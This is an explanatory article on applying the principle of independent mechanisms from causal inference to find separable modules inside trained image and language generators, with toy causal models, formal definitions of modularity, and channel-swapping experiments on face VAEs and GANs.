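# Finding Modules in Pretrained Generative Models with the Principle of Independent Mechanisms

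## The principle of independent mechanisms and why it was applied to generators

A generative model is a program that produces new images or text resembling a set of examples. The widely used ones are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. The principle of independent mechanisms comes from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations and predict the effects of changes. According to the principle, the processes that together generate data are separate, so each can change while the others stay the same.

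Since 2018, researchers have used this idea to look for modules in trained generators. A module is, roughly, a group of internal variables that an experimenter can change without disturbing the rest. For example, one group might control the hair in a generated portrait without affecting the face. Researchers test for modules by changing some of the network's internal values and looking at the output. The first experiments used face generators that are now mostly of historical interest. Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for modules in language models and in diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step.

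### Altitude and temperature

Cities at high altitude tend to be cold. That is a correlation, and a table of cities does not settle whether altitude affects temperature or the other way round. Anyone who has climbed a mountain knows the answer, and a structural causal model is a way of writing the answer down. It is a list of assignments, one per variable, each of which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything left out. With altitude *A* in kilometres and average temperature *T* in degrees Celsius, a toy version is

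*A* := *N*₁

*T* := 25 − 6.5 × *A* + *N*₂

The 25 is invented, and the 6.5 is roughly how many degrees the air cools per kilometre of height. A mechanism is the process behind one of these lines, here the physics by which altitude determines temperature. An ordinary equation can be read in either direction, but the colon before the equals sign makes this one asymmetric. *Group invariance principles for causal generative models* (Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues, 2017) explains that the symbol marks the left side as defined from the right, and that the relation should still hold when an outside intervention changes the variables on the right.

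Such interference is called an intervention. It replaces one assignment and leaves the others unchanged. Setting *A* := 2 by raising a city from one kilometre to two lowers its temperature by 6.5 degrees, while setting *T* := 30 by heating the city doesn't change its altitude. Observing that a city averages 5 degrees suggests that it is at a high altitude, but if we know that its residents cooled it to 5 degrees, we can't infer anything about its altitude from that temperature.

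A counterfactual is a question about one particular case, such as what *this* city's temperature would have been at two kilometres. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) lays out the standard calculation in three steps, which we can apply to the toy model. First, we observe that the city lies at one kilometre and averages 17 degrees. Second, we infer the noise from the formula, which gives 18.5 degrees without it, so *N*₂ must be −1.5 for this city, perhaps because of a cold wind. Third, we set the altitude to two kilometres and hold the noise at that value, which gives 25 − 13 − 1.5 = 10.5 degrees. This is lower than the 12 degrees of an average city at two kilometres because the counterfactual keeps this city's noise.

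### One principle, two readings

*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, preprint 2008, journal version 2010) gave the independence of mechanisms a mathematical form and treated it as a first principle. Later work on generators repeats the wording of a 2017 textbook by Jonas Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, in which the mechanisms neither influence nor inform one another. These are two different claims, and *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) includes both. The first is that intervening on one mechanism does not change any other, and the second is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about any other.

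In the cities example, the first reading means that raising a city to a higher altitude would change its temperature but not the physics of air. The second means that knowing where people built cities doesn't help us work out how fast air cools with height.

The second reading is the less obvious of the two, and Janzing and Schölkopf made it exact. They picture a cause *X* as a source that emits values and the mechanism as a machine that turns each value into an effect *Y*. If the design of the source resembles the design of the machine, something other than the emitted values must connect them. To measure resemblance they use Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given description. Their postulate is that, up to a constant,

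*K*(joint distribution) = sum over all variables of *K*(distribution of the variable given its direct causes)

If one mechanism held information about another, a program could reuse it, and the left side would come out smaller than the right.

Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate the principle with a fair coin *X*, which takes the values −1 and +1, and a variable *Y* that follows a bell curve of width σ centred on μ − λ or μ + λ, depending on the coin. In the causal direction, from *X* to *Y*, the distribution of the coin does not depend on μ, λ or σ. If the same data are described as if *Y* caused *X*, the distribution of *Y* has two humps and takes μ, λ and σ to specify. The mechanism that produces *X* from *Y* must then output +1 with probability ½(1 + tanh(λ(*y* − μ)/σ²)), which depends on the same three parameters. The distribution and the mechanism are supposed to be unrelated, but if the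 parameters of one are changed without the other, the data no longer form two bell curves. Janzing and Schölkopf reject the backwards description for this reason alone, without needing to compare it with the forward one.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so applying the second reading requires a substitute. Besserve, Janzing, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed one in a 2017 paper. Their method tests whether a random transformation of one part of the model changes some simple property of the result. Their example is a picture of a red triangle overlapping a yellow square, in which the visible edges lie on seven straight lines, four for the square and three for the triangle. The picture could also show a notched yellow shape in front of a red one, with the notch lined up so that it looks like a square behind a triangle. Rotating the yellow object at random still gives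 seven lines if it is a square, but usually gives at least nine if it is the notched shape. The notched-shape explanation therefore requires a coincidence between the object's shape and its placement, which the principle forbids. Earlier methods of this kind dealt with a single cause and a single effect, but this one also covers models with unobserved variables, such as image generators.

### What is left of the second reading

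Lange and Kording argue that the two readings should count as separate principles, and that the second is often unhelpful. People who enter a dim, unfamiliar room and find a push button where they would expect a toggle switch readily guess that it works the lights. Similar objects have similar causal properties, so knowing how switches work gives people information about how buttons work. A learner who followed the second reading would treat every mechanism as an independent draw from the set of possible mechanisms and would have to start over with each new device.

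One reply comes from Janzing and Schölkopf's original paper. When two variables arise from their causes by the same complicated rule, they infer a further causal link that explains the match, and they mention the case of two machines with the same engineer. Buttons and switches also share a history of design. This reply preserves the principle as a claim about the world, which Lange and Kording do not really dispute. They object that the principle isn't useful, and they seem right. In a house or an animal, nearly everything shares a designer or an ancestor with everything else, so assuming by default that mechanisms share no information will be wrong most of the time.

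This argument does not affect the first reading. Even if a button resembles a switch, rewiring one need not rewire the other. Lange and Kording call this kind of modularity foundational because the standard rules for calculating the effects of interventions do not exist without it. They also report an objection from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright that many real systems divide into components in a way people find intuitive and useful, yet no physically possible intervention targets just one component. The first reading is therefore an assumption to check for each system.

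A single training run sets all of a network's weights together, on the same data, so there is little reason to expect that one part of the network carries no information about another. The second reading is therefore a poor starting assumption for trained networks. But Cartwright's objection is also much weaker for them, because an experimenter can overwrite any number in a network.

### A generator as a causal model

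The first experiments in this line of work used two kinds of image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design introduced in 2014, trains two networks together. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates which images in a mixture of real photographs and generated images are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify the images more accurately and the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the generator is of interest.

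The variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in 2013, has an encoder that compresses each training image into a short list of numbers, with some randomness mixed in, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. A penalty during training keeps these lists close to a fixed distribution, usually a bell curve. After training, the decoder can be used without the encoder as a generator, which turns a list drawn from that distribution into a new image.

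In both designs, the latent variables are the random numbers at the input. They pass through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. In the convolutional networks common in image generation, each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds one number for every position in a coarse version of the picture. The last layer outputs three channels, the red, green and blue of the finished image.

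A generator already has the form of a structural causal model. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) treats the latent variables as the noise, the channels of a layer as internal variables, the image as the final effect, and the network's operations as the assignments. This causal model is unusually easy to work with because the program defines the graph and draws the noise, which can be recorded. To obtain a counterfactual image, the experimenter runs the generator again from the same latent variables and overwrites a channel during the run.

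The first reading of the principle literally holds in every neural network, even one with random weights, because overwriting one channel does not change the weights that compute any other. The research is therefore about the mechanisms in the world that produced the photographs, such as whatever gives a person a hair colour or puts a tree behind them. A network's channels may not correspond to these mechanisms. One channel may contribute to the hair, the background and the shadow under the chin. Later layers are a further obstacle, since training fitted their weights to the usual combinations of values. Besserve and colleagues warn that some interventions yield images the unaltered model could never have produced, for example because a very large value in one unit saturates the units after it. Some of these images are ruined, while others are sensible pictures of something new.

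A large part of the appeal of finding modules is being able to place an object against a background it never had in the training data. Besserve and colleagues give the example of an elephant in a china shop, which people can easily imagine. If the generator has separate modules for objects and backgrounds, a user can make such a picture by changing one of them, without retraining.

### Hair colour and skin colour

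Researchers were already looking for separable parts in generators, mostly among the latent variables. Their goal, called disentanglement, was to have one latent variable for each meaningful property of the image. Without labels for these properties, the usual approach has been to require that the variables be statistically independent, meaning that the value of one does not help to predict the value of another. This requirement differs from the principle of independent mechanisms, despite sounding similar, and in practice it can be the wrong one.

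Besserve and colleagues give the example of skin colour and hair colour. In photographs of people the two are correlated, because both depend on ancestry. A small causal model has the same feature. Let *G* stand for ancestry, and let

*S* := *G* + *N*₁ (skin)

*H* := *G* + *N*₂ (hair)

where *G* and the two noise terms are independent and have equal variance. The correlation between *S* and *H* is then ½, so each helps to predict the other. Yet anyone can dye their hair. Dyeing replaces the second assignment with *H* := blue, and the first assignment, along with the person's skin, stays as it was. The variables are statistically dependent and the mechanisms are independent.

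Suppose a generator had one latent variable for skin colour alone and another for hair colour alone. It draws its latent variables independently, so the two colours would be uncorrelated in its images, unlike in the photographs. A generator that matches the data well therefore cannot have this pair of latent variables. Requiring statistical independence thus makes separate control conflict with accuracy. Francesco Locatello and colleagues also showed in 2018 that this requirement does not identify a single correct set of variables, even when the true factors are independent.

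Channels deeper in the network avoid the dilemma. A group of channels for hair and a group for skin can both depend on the same latent variables, so their values will be correlated across images, as they should be. The experimenter can still overwrite one group and keep the other. The formal definition of a module specifies how freely the two groups' values must combine, but it doesn't require zero correlation. Besserve and colleagues therefore moved the search from the latent variables to the internal ones.

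Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that such groups exist. It rewards a generator for matching the distribution of the examples, and models that match equally well can respond differently to a change. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) restates a standard result from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The same correlation between two variables can arise because the first causes the second, because the second causes the first, or because a third causes both, but an intervention has different effects in each case. Similarly, a generator that doubles its input and then triples the result gives the same outputs as one that triples first and then doubles. But adding one to the intermediate value raises the output by three in the first generator and by two in the second. The training data contain only final outputs, so they can't be used to tell the two generators apart.

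*A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2020) addresses the hardest version of this problem, in which neither the latent variables nor the hidden layers correspond to measured quantities. If the layers matched the true causal process, changing one of them would alter the generated images much as a real change in the world would alter photographs. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the layers match, by checking whether a network trained only to imitate data contains parts that they can change separately.

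## What counts as a module in a trained generator

A module is a part of a generator that can change separately from the rest. Besserve and colleagues count a group of internal variables as a module if every value the group can take is compatible with every value the rest of its layer can take. For example, a group of hair channels is a module if any hair the network can produce goes with any face and background it can produce. The idea grew out of a workshop paper by Besserve, Sun and Schölkopf (2018), *Intrinsic disentanglement*, which looked for modules among the weights of a face-generating VAE. The later version uses internal variables instead.

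### From latent variables to image

Besserve and colleagues treat a generator as a structural causal model, which they call a causal generative model. Each latent variable ranges over an interval, and every combination of latent values can occur. The assignments are continuous and add no noise, so the latent values determine all the other variables.

Picking one hidden layer splits the computation in two:

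*z* → *v* → *y*

Here *z* is the list of latent values, *v* = *f*(*z*) is the list of all values in the layer, and *y* = *g*(*v*) is the image.

The latent variables can take any combination of values within their ranges, but the layer values *v* are limited to the set *S* of combinations that some latent input produces. For example, one of the face GANs in the experiments feeds 150 latent variables into a layer of 128 channels, each a four-by-four grid, which makes 2,048 numbers. Because these numbers depend on only 150 inputs, *S* is a thin slice of the combinations that 2,048 free numbers could take. Whether a group of channels is a module depends entirely on the shape of *S*.

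### Counterfactual images

Overwriting a group of internal variables, *E*, and rerunning the network gives a counterfactual image for one draw of *z*. Besserve and colleagues define a counterfactual mapping to describe what the intervention does to images in general. The mapping takes an image *y*, recovers the *z* that produced it, and reruns the network from that *z* with *E* overwritten. It is faithful if it turns every image the generator can produce into one the generator can also produce.

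Recovering *z* from *y* is possible only if no two latent inputs give the same image. The framework therefore assumes that the generator is one-to-one and has a continuous inverse. If all the latent variables are bounded, as in many GANs, a one-to-one generator has a continuous inverse by a standard theorem. A VAE's Gaussian latent variables are unbounded, so Besserve and colleagues propose restricting them to a box that covers most of the probability.

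The assumption that a generator is one-to-one may fail when it uses the ReLU function, as many do. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so inputs that differ only in the negative numbers they lead to become identical. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proved that a ReLU layer can be one-to-one on all inputs only if it has at least twice as many outputs as inputs. At exactly twice as many, half of the rows of weights must be negative multiples of the other half. The face GAN goes from 2,048 numbers to 4,096 and then 8,192, exactly doubling each time, so its weights would need this pattern, and nothing in ordinary training favors it.

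The assumption can still hold, because a layer only needs to keep apart the inputs it actually receives. Puthawala and colleagues point out that a layer can merge some inputs and still be one-to-one on a restricted set. They also show that a layer with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of erasing them, merges no inputs if its weights lose no information. Invertibility remains an assumption for a trained ReLU generator, but the experiments don't need it because they start from a recorded *z*.

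### Disentangled at the input or inside

Let *T* be some transformation of images, such as one that lightens the hair. Besserve and colleagues call *T* extrinsically disentangled if changing a single latent variable has the same effect. In symbols,

*T*(*g*(*f*(*z*))) = *g*(*f*(*T*′(*z*)))

where *T*′ changes one component of *z* and leaves the others alone. This is the usual goal of disentanglement research, and it has the drawback already seen with hair colour and skin colour.

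Intrinsic disentanglement moves the same requirement one step later:

*T*(*g*(*v*)) = *g*(*T*′(*v*))

Now *T*′ changes only the internal variables in *E*, which may be correlated with the rest of the layer.

By the first half of Proposition 1, a counterfactual mapping is faithful if and only if it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to the group *E* that the experimenter overwrites. Overwriting *E* changes only the variables in *E*, so the mapping already has the form *g*(*T*′(*v*)). Intrinsic disentanglement also requires *T* to turn possible images into possible images, which a faithful mapping does by definition. Conversely, any disentangled mapping is faithful because the definition of intrinsic disentanglement only admits transformations that stay within the possible images.

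This result is nearly true by definition. It also covers one intervention at a time, but a module has to tolerate a range of interventions.

### Every combination must occur

The Cartesian product of two sets is the set of all pairs with one member from each. Let *S*_E be the set of values that the group *E* takes across all latent inputs, and let *S*_rest be the same for the other variables in the layer. Besserve and colleagues define *E* as modular when

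*S* = *S*_E × *S*_rest

Two latent variables, each between 0 and 1, are enough to see what this involves. Suppose first that the layer is

*V*₁ = *z*₁, *V*₂ = *z*₂

The possible pairs (*V*₁, *V*₂) fill the unit square. For any value of *V*₁ from one sample and any value of *V*₂ from another, some latent input produces both together, so every swap is allowed and each variable is a module.

Now suppose that

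*V*₁ = *z*₁, *V*₂ = *z*₁ + 0.1 × *z*₂

Here *V*₁ still runs from 0 to 1, and *V*₂ from 0 to 1.1. But *V*₂ − *V*₁ equals 0.1 × *z*₂, so it always lies between 0 and 0.1, and the possible pairs form a narrow diagonal band. For example, one sample with *z*₁ = 0.9 has *V*₁ = 0.9, and another with *z*₁ = 0.1 and *z*₂ = 0.5 has *V*₂ = 0.15. The hybrid (0.9, 0.15) has a difference of −0.75, so no latent input produces it. If the latent values are uniformly distributed, fewer than one in ten hybrids of randomly drawn samples falls inside the band.

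By Proposition 2, if *E* is modular, every transformation of its values that stays within *S*_E is disentangled. Replacing the values of *E* in any layer state that occurs with others from *S*_E gives another state in *S*, because *S* contains all combinations. Some latent input therefore produces the new state, and the unaltered generator could have made the resulting image. Values taken from a second sample are guaranteed to lie in *S*_E, even though the set itself is unknown, so the experiments use hybrids instead of constants chosen by hand.

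The converse of Proposition 2 is false, so variables may not be modules even if all their hybrids look good. The diagonal band gives a counterexample if the "image" consists of two numbers, *V*₁ and *V*₂ − *V*₁, with the second clipped to the range from 0 to 0.1, which a few ReLU units can do. This generator is one-to-one on ordinary inputs. The impossible hybrid (0.9, 0.15) produces the image (0.9, 0), the same as the ordinary input *z*₁ = 0.9, *z*₂ = 0, because the clipping discards what the second sample contributed. Every hybrid produces an ordinary image, although neither variable is a module.

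A module can contain any number of variables. Besserve and colleagues argue that single neurons are often too small a unit, because the activity of several neurons can be so closely tied that changing one alone makes no sense. They look for modules at an intermediate, or "mesoscopic", scale, and call a division of a whole layer into modules a disentangled representation.

The paper's appendix extends the term "disentangled" from single transformations to families of transformations. Hair colour counts as disentangled if all the transformations that change only hair colour act on the same group of variables. It is disentangled from hair length if the transformations for length act on a group that doesn't overlap with the first.

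*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar definition, based on the mathematics of symmetry. In its example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and a disentangled representation has a separate subspace for each change. Besserve and colleagues argue that this definition is a special case of their own, which also applies to continuous transformations that do not form a symmetry group.

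Both approaches rule out some divisions that sound natural. If each of two transformations reads and changes only its own module, their order doesn't matter. But order does matter for rotations about different axes in three dimensions. A book turned 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another ends up in a different orientation than if the turns were made in the opposite order. Higgins and colleagues conclude that rotations about all three axes have to share a single subspace.

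### Shared latent ancestors

The second half of Proposition 1 gives a condition under which no testing is needed. A latent ancestor of an internal variable is a latent variable that leads to it through a chain of assignments. If *E* and the rest of the layer share no latent ancestors, every intervention that gives *E* values from *S*_E is faithful. This is because separate sets of latent variables determine *E* and the rest of the layer. All combinations of latent values can occur, so each value of *E* in *S*_E can occur with any values the rest of the layer can take, and *S* is a full product.

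The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Let

*V*₁ = *z*₁, *V*₂ = *z*₂ raised to the power 1 + *z*₁

Both variables depend on *z*₁ and are correlated. With *z*₂ uniform, the average of *V*₂ falls from 1/2 when *z*₁ is 0 to 1/3 when *z*₁ is 1. But for every value of *z*₁, *V*₂ covers the range from 0 to 1, so the possible pairs fill the square. The hybrid (0.9, 0.15), which was impossible in the band, now comes from *z*₁ = 0.9 and *z*₂ ≈ 0.37.

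Real generators usually fail the ancestor condition. The face models in these experiments begin with a fully connected layer, in which every latent variable feeds every unit, so any two groups of channels share all their latent ancestors. Researchers therefore can't tell from the connections alone whether a group is a module, and have to intervene and observe the effect. Besserve and colleagues sort channels into candidate groups by which parts of the image they affect.

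Large groups of channels in a network like the face GAN are very unlikely to be modules in the exact sense. If the GAN is one-to-one, *S* has 150 dimensions, one for each latent variable. The product *S*_E × *S*_rest has as many dimensions as its two factors combined, so it can equal *S* only if the two groups divide the 150 dimensions between them. But each half of the first layer holds about a thousand numbers, all of which depend on all the latent variables, and will normally vary in 150 independent ways by itself. The product then has 300 dimensions, and *S* is only a 150-dimensional subset of it.

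A group of channels that is not strictly a module may still come close. Suppose *V*₁ = *z*₁, *V*₂ = *z*₂ and *V*₃ = 0.001 × *z*₁. *V*₁ is not a module, because *V*₃ determines its value. But every hybrid lies within 0.001 of a state that occurs, and the difference would hardly affect later layers. In the abstract of the published paper, Besserve and colleagues claim only that groups of channels are modular "to a certain degree", which is as much as anyone should expect, although the definition itself does not allow for degrees.

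A measure from a neighbouring field could supply them. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) trains encoders whose learned factors can take all combinations of values. It measures the shortfall as the largest distance from any recombination to the nearest state that occurs. This distance is about 0.71 for the diagonal band, because the corner (1, 0) is that far from the nearest possible pair, (0.5, 0.5). It is about 0.001 for the example with *V*₃.

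Using this on whole layers would be difficult because a finite sample leaves gaps throughout a space of thousands of dimensions, so even a perfect product would seem incomplete. Roth and colleagues compare factors only in pairs, partly because no dataset of realistic size contains every combination. Besserve and colleagues instead judge their hybrids by the images, which is weaker evidence, as the band with the repairing layer shows.

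The exact definition is even harder to satisfy for language models. A standard language model computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each word or word fragment of a prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last position. Two prompts can share that hidden state only for a vanishingly small set of weights, which random initialisation avoids and gradient descent does not enter. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same last hidden state.

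Language models have the invertibility that ReLU image generators may lack, but this makes modules harder to find. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, say *N*, and each has its own hidden state. If each half of a hidden state is enough to identify the prompt, there are *N* × *N* ways to pair a first half with a second half, and a pair taken from two different prompts never matches the state of any prompt. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers only whole states, but each half contains thousands of numbers, so it probably is enough to identify the prompt in most cases. Researchers who look for modules in language models therefore need a different test.

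### Possible, probable and meaningful

By design, the definition does not depend on how often a combination occurs, so hair and skin can be correlated and still be separate. Roth and colleagues make the same choice in their example of cows, which photographs usually show on grass. The cow and the background still count as separate because a cow on sand is possible, even if unlikely.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) proves that features that don't causally affect each other can take all combinations of values, as long as no common cause makes a combination impossible. A common cause may still make some combinations rare. In the paper's example of an animal dataset, "is a rabbit" rules out "is in the sea", so the two features cannot count as disentangled.

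The condition on common causes is plausible for many features of the world but much less plausible inside a network. Channels in the same layer have no causal effect on one another, but in the diagonal band *V*₁ and *V*₂ cannot take every combination of their values, because their common cause *z*₁ determines *V*₁ without noise.

Ignoring probability also makes the definition sensitive to events that never happen in practice. If we draw *z*₁ and *z*₂ in the earlier formulas for the diagonal band from standard bell curves, the hybrid (0.9, 0.15) becomes possible, because *z*₂ can be −7.5. A value that low or lower turns up about three times in a hundred trillion draws. All other combinations are possible too, so *V*₁ strictly meets the definition of a module. If we cut off the tails at −3 and 3, in line with the proposal for VAEs, the difference between the two variables can't exceed 0.3 and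 *V*₁ stops being a module. The generator's ordinary samples are almost the same in both cases, so we learn little about the network from a result that changes with the cut-off.

Exact modularity is also in tension with the hope of producing an elephant in a china shop. If objects and backgrounds are exact modules, the generator could already have produced every hybrid from some latent input, even if the hybrid is new compared with the training photographs. Going beyond the generator's existing range requires an unfaithful intervention, and these sometimes work. Lachapelle and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, trained decoders on pictures of two balls that were never both in the upper half. A decoder that computes a separate picture from each group of latent variables and adds them up could draw both balls there,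 while an ordinary decoder could not. A combination that never occurred in training can therefore be harmless if the later computation treats the two groups separately, but the shape of *S* doesn't show whether it does.

The definition also doesn't guarantee that a module corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Suppose *z*₁ controls the face and *z*₂ the background, and the layer twists the unit square. The twist rotates points around the centre (0.5, 0.5) by an angle that falls steadily from 90 degrees at the centre to zero at a distance of 0.5. Points further out stay where they are. This map is continuous and one-to-one, and it covers the whole square, so *V*₁ and *V*₂ are both modules.

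Suppose one sample has face 0.75 and background 0.5, and another has face 0.5 and the same background. After the twist, their layer values are about (0.68, 0.68) and (0.5, 0.5). The hybrid that takes *V*₁ from the second sample and *V*₂ from the first is (0.5, 0.68), and undoing the twist gives a face of 0.65 and a background of 0.59. The hybrid's background differs from the one both samples share, even though the swap was faithful and involved an exact module.

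Adding statistical independence to the definition would not help. The twist preserves areas, so if *z*₁ and *z*₂ are uniform and independent, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are as well. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar map for independent latent variables with other smooth distributions. The map converts each variable to a bell curve, rotates the result and converts it back. The rotation mixes the variables but leaves their round, bell-shaped joint distribution unchanged, so the mixed variables end up with exactly the same distribution as the originals.

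Higgins and colleagues faced the same difficulty. The symmetries of their grid world can sometimes be divided in a way that mixes colour with position, and under their definition that division is as valid as the natural one. They suggest that an agent could discover the natural division by acting on the world and observing what stays the same. Someone studying a trained generator can do something similar by swapping a group of channels and checking whether the hair changes while the face and background do not.

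## Face generators: finding modules by swapping channels

In a July 2018 workshop paper, Besserve and colleagues reported that the weights in different layers of a face VAE were somewhat modular and that changing the training could make them more so. In a preprint later that year, they studied channels instead of weights, testing them by swapping them between generated portraits. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2019) applied the method to BigGAN, a much larger generator of animals and objects, in *Exploiting the modularity of deep networks to generate visual counterfactuals*. The 2020 conference paper covered both faces and BigGAN. Besserve and colleagues later asked whether generative models can also make predictions about environments that nobody has observed.

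The face generators were trained on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The photographs are aligned, so the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same place in each one. The method depends on this alignment because it identifies channels by the part of the picture they change.

### Making a hybrid

An experimenter draws two lists of latent values, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and runs the generator on each to produce two portraits, Original 1 and Original 2. In both runs, the experimenter records the values of every channel in one hidden layer. The experimenter then picks a group of channels, *E*, and builds a new state for that layer, using the values from Original 2 for the channels in *E* and the values from Original 1 for all the others. The remaining layers turn this state into a picture, the hybrid. If *E* is a module for hair, the hybrid should show the first person with the second person's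 hair.

A single hybrid only shows what happened to one pair of people. To find out what a group does in general, Besserve and colleagues average the change over many pairs and call the result an influence map:

*IM*(*E*) = mean over *z*₁ and *z*₂ of | *Y*(*z*₁, with *E* taken from *z*₂) − *Y*(*z*₁) |

Here *Y*(*z*₁) is Original 1 and the other term is the hybrid. The subtraction is pixel by pixel, so the map is the same size as the portrait. Averaging over red, green and blue gives a grey image in which lighter pixels changed more. Averaging that image over all pixels gives a single number for the strength of the group's effect.

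A toy generator with two channels and three pixels shows how this works. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let

hair pixel = *V*₁

hairline pixel = *V*₁ + *V*₂

cheek pixel = 2 × *V*₂

Two independent draws of such a number differ by 1/3 on average. Swapping *V*₁ therefore gives the influence map (1/3, 1/3, 0), and swapping *V*₂ gives (0, 1/3, 2/3). Without the absolute value, both maps would be zero everywhere, because the second person's value is above the first person's as often as it is below, and the changes would cancel.

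Besserve and colleagues compare the formula to the average treatment effect in medicine, which is the average difference between patients' outcomes with and without a drug. In a clinical trial, each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so researchers never see both outcomes for the same person. Researchers studying a generator can see both by running it twice from the same *z*₁.

Influence maps show where a group of channels acts and how strongly, but not what it changes there. A channel that turns black hair blond could have nearly the same map as one that makes short hair long.

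### Sorting the channels

A layer of 64 channels contains about 18 billion billion possible groups, far too many to try. Besserve and colleagues instead start from single channels and merge the ones that act in similar places:

1. Swap each channel by itself, over many pairs of samples, and compute its influence map.
2. Smooth each map by replacing every pixel with the average of a small rectangle around it.
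3. Find the 75th percentile of the values in each map. Set the pixels above it to 1 and all others to 0.
4. Write each map as one long row of pixels and stack the rows into a matrix *S*, with one row per channel.
5. Choose a number of clusters, *K*, and approximate *S* by a product *W* × *H* in which no entry is negative.
6. Assign each channel to the cluster with the largest weight in its row of *W*.
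7. Swap all the channels of a cluster together and look at the hybrids.

Step 5 is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each of the *K* rows of *H* is a template, which looks like a picture when arranged back into a square, and each row of *W* lists how much of every template goes into one channel's map. A channel with weights of 0.9 for a face template, 0.2 for a hair template and 0 for a background template would join the face cluster. Since no entry is negative, templates can add up but never cancel. Besserve and colleagues chose this technique because it had been used before to split images into meaningful parts.

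The threshold in step 3 marks at most a quarter of the pixels in every map, or 1,024 of the 4,096 in a 64-by-64 portrait. Suppose a channel controls the lighting and brightens the whole picture. The threshold keeps only the quarter of the pixels that brighten most, and if that quarter is the face, the channel ends up in the face cluster. A module for lighting therefore couldn't show up as its own cluster, however cleanly the generator separated lighting from everything else.

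Sorting channels by location also doesn't test whether they meet the definition of a module. Suppose one channel sets hair colour, another sets eyebrow colour, and the second always copies the first. Neither can take a new value without the other, so they belong in the same module. But they act in different places, so the procedure may put them in different clusters. Channels for hair colour and hair length would land in the same cluster even if they combined freely. The clusters are therefore only candidates, and the evidence that they are modules has to come from the hybrids.

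### An idealised generator

Proposition 3 of the 2020 paper proves that the procedure gives the right answer for one simplified kind of generator. Its hidden layer consists of *K* blocks of channels, each of which depends on its own latent variables and influences a fixed region of the picture. The regions may overlap, but each block must control some part of the picture alone. The layers grow in size towards the output, and the weights are random. Under these conditions, the blocks are modules, and factorising the thresholded maps recovers them.

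In Besserve and colleagues' proof sketch, the blocks share no latent ancestors, so their values can combine freely, which makes each block a module. Because the layers grow and the weights are random, the generator is one-to-one, and swapping any channel in a block changes all of that block's region and nothing outside it. All channels in a block therefore have the same map after thresholding, so *S* has only *K* different rows, which are the templates. A known theorem about non-negative factorisation guarantees that no other set of *K* templates reproduces *S*, apart from reordered or scaled versions of these.

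The requirement that each block controls some region alone is what makes the answer unique. Take a portrait with one hair pixel and one face pixel, and three modules: hair, face and lighting. Their maps are

hair: (1, 0)

face: (0, 1)

lighting: (1, 1)

The lighting map is the sum of the other two. A factorisation with three templates could include lighting as one of them, or it could equally well describe the lighting channels as a mixture of hair and face, in which case the third template could be anything. No pixel belongs only to lighting, so the maps aren't enough to determine which description is correct. A better threshold wouldn't fix this.

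In trained face generators, unlike in the simplified model, the first layer is fully connected, so no group of channels has its own latent variables. The 75th-percentile threshold also recovers a region in full only if the region fills no more than a quarter of the picture, and three regions that together cover a whole portrait can't all be that small. Most importantly, the factorisation returns *K* clusters for any set of maps, including those from a generator with no modules. Proposition 3 makes the procedure reasonable to try, but the clusters it returns are not evidence that a trained generator has modules.

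### Background, face and hair

The clearest results come from a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight, β, on the penalty that keeps the encoder's output close to a bell curve. Besserve and colleagues trained one with 128 latent variables that produces portraits of 64 by 64 pixels. For most of the hybrids, they encoded real photographs into latent values instead of drawing those values at random. They swapped channels in an intermediate layer, the earliest of the three they studied.

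With *K* set to 3, the templates were easy to interpret, with one covering the background, one the face and one the hair. When Besserve and colleagues swapped the face cluster, the hybrid showed the facial features of Original 2 and kept the hair of Original 1, with no visible seams.

The architecture doesn't guarantee this result. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so nothing ties a particular channel to the hair. A channel has a local influence only if its values in one part of the grid vary more from person to person than its values elsewhere, or if later layers respond more strongly to its values there. In a network with random weights, most channels would probably affect the whole picture. The local maps therefore show that training made channels specialize, at least by location.

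To check that the clusters were not an accident of the factorisation, Besserve and colleagues randomly divided the influence maps into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two of the parts, so that the runs shared one part. They then matched the clusters of the two runs as closely as possible and counted how many of the shared maps got the same label both times. They repeated the test 20 times. Agreement was above 90 per cent with three clusters and considerably lower with four.

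For a layer of 64 channels, the shared part contains about 21 maps, so agreement above 90 per cent means that at most about two of them changed cluster. Random labels would agree on a little more than a third. The templates were also stable, with an average cosine similarity between runs of about 0.9, where 1 means identical in shape and 0 means no shared pixels. The usual alternative, k-means, assigns each map to the nearest of *K* average maps, and it gave less consistent clusters than the factorisation.

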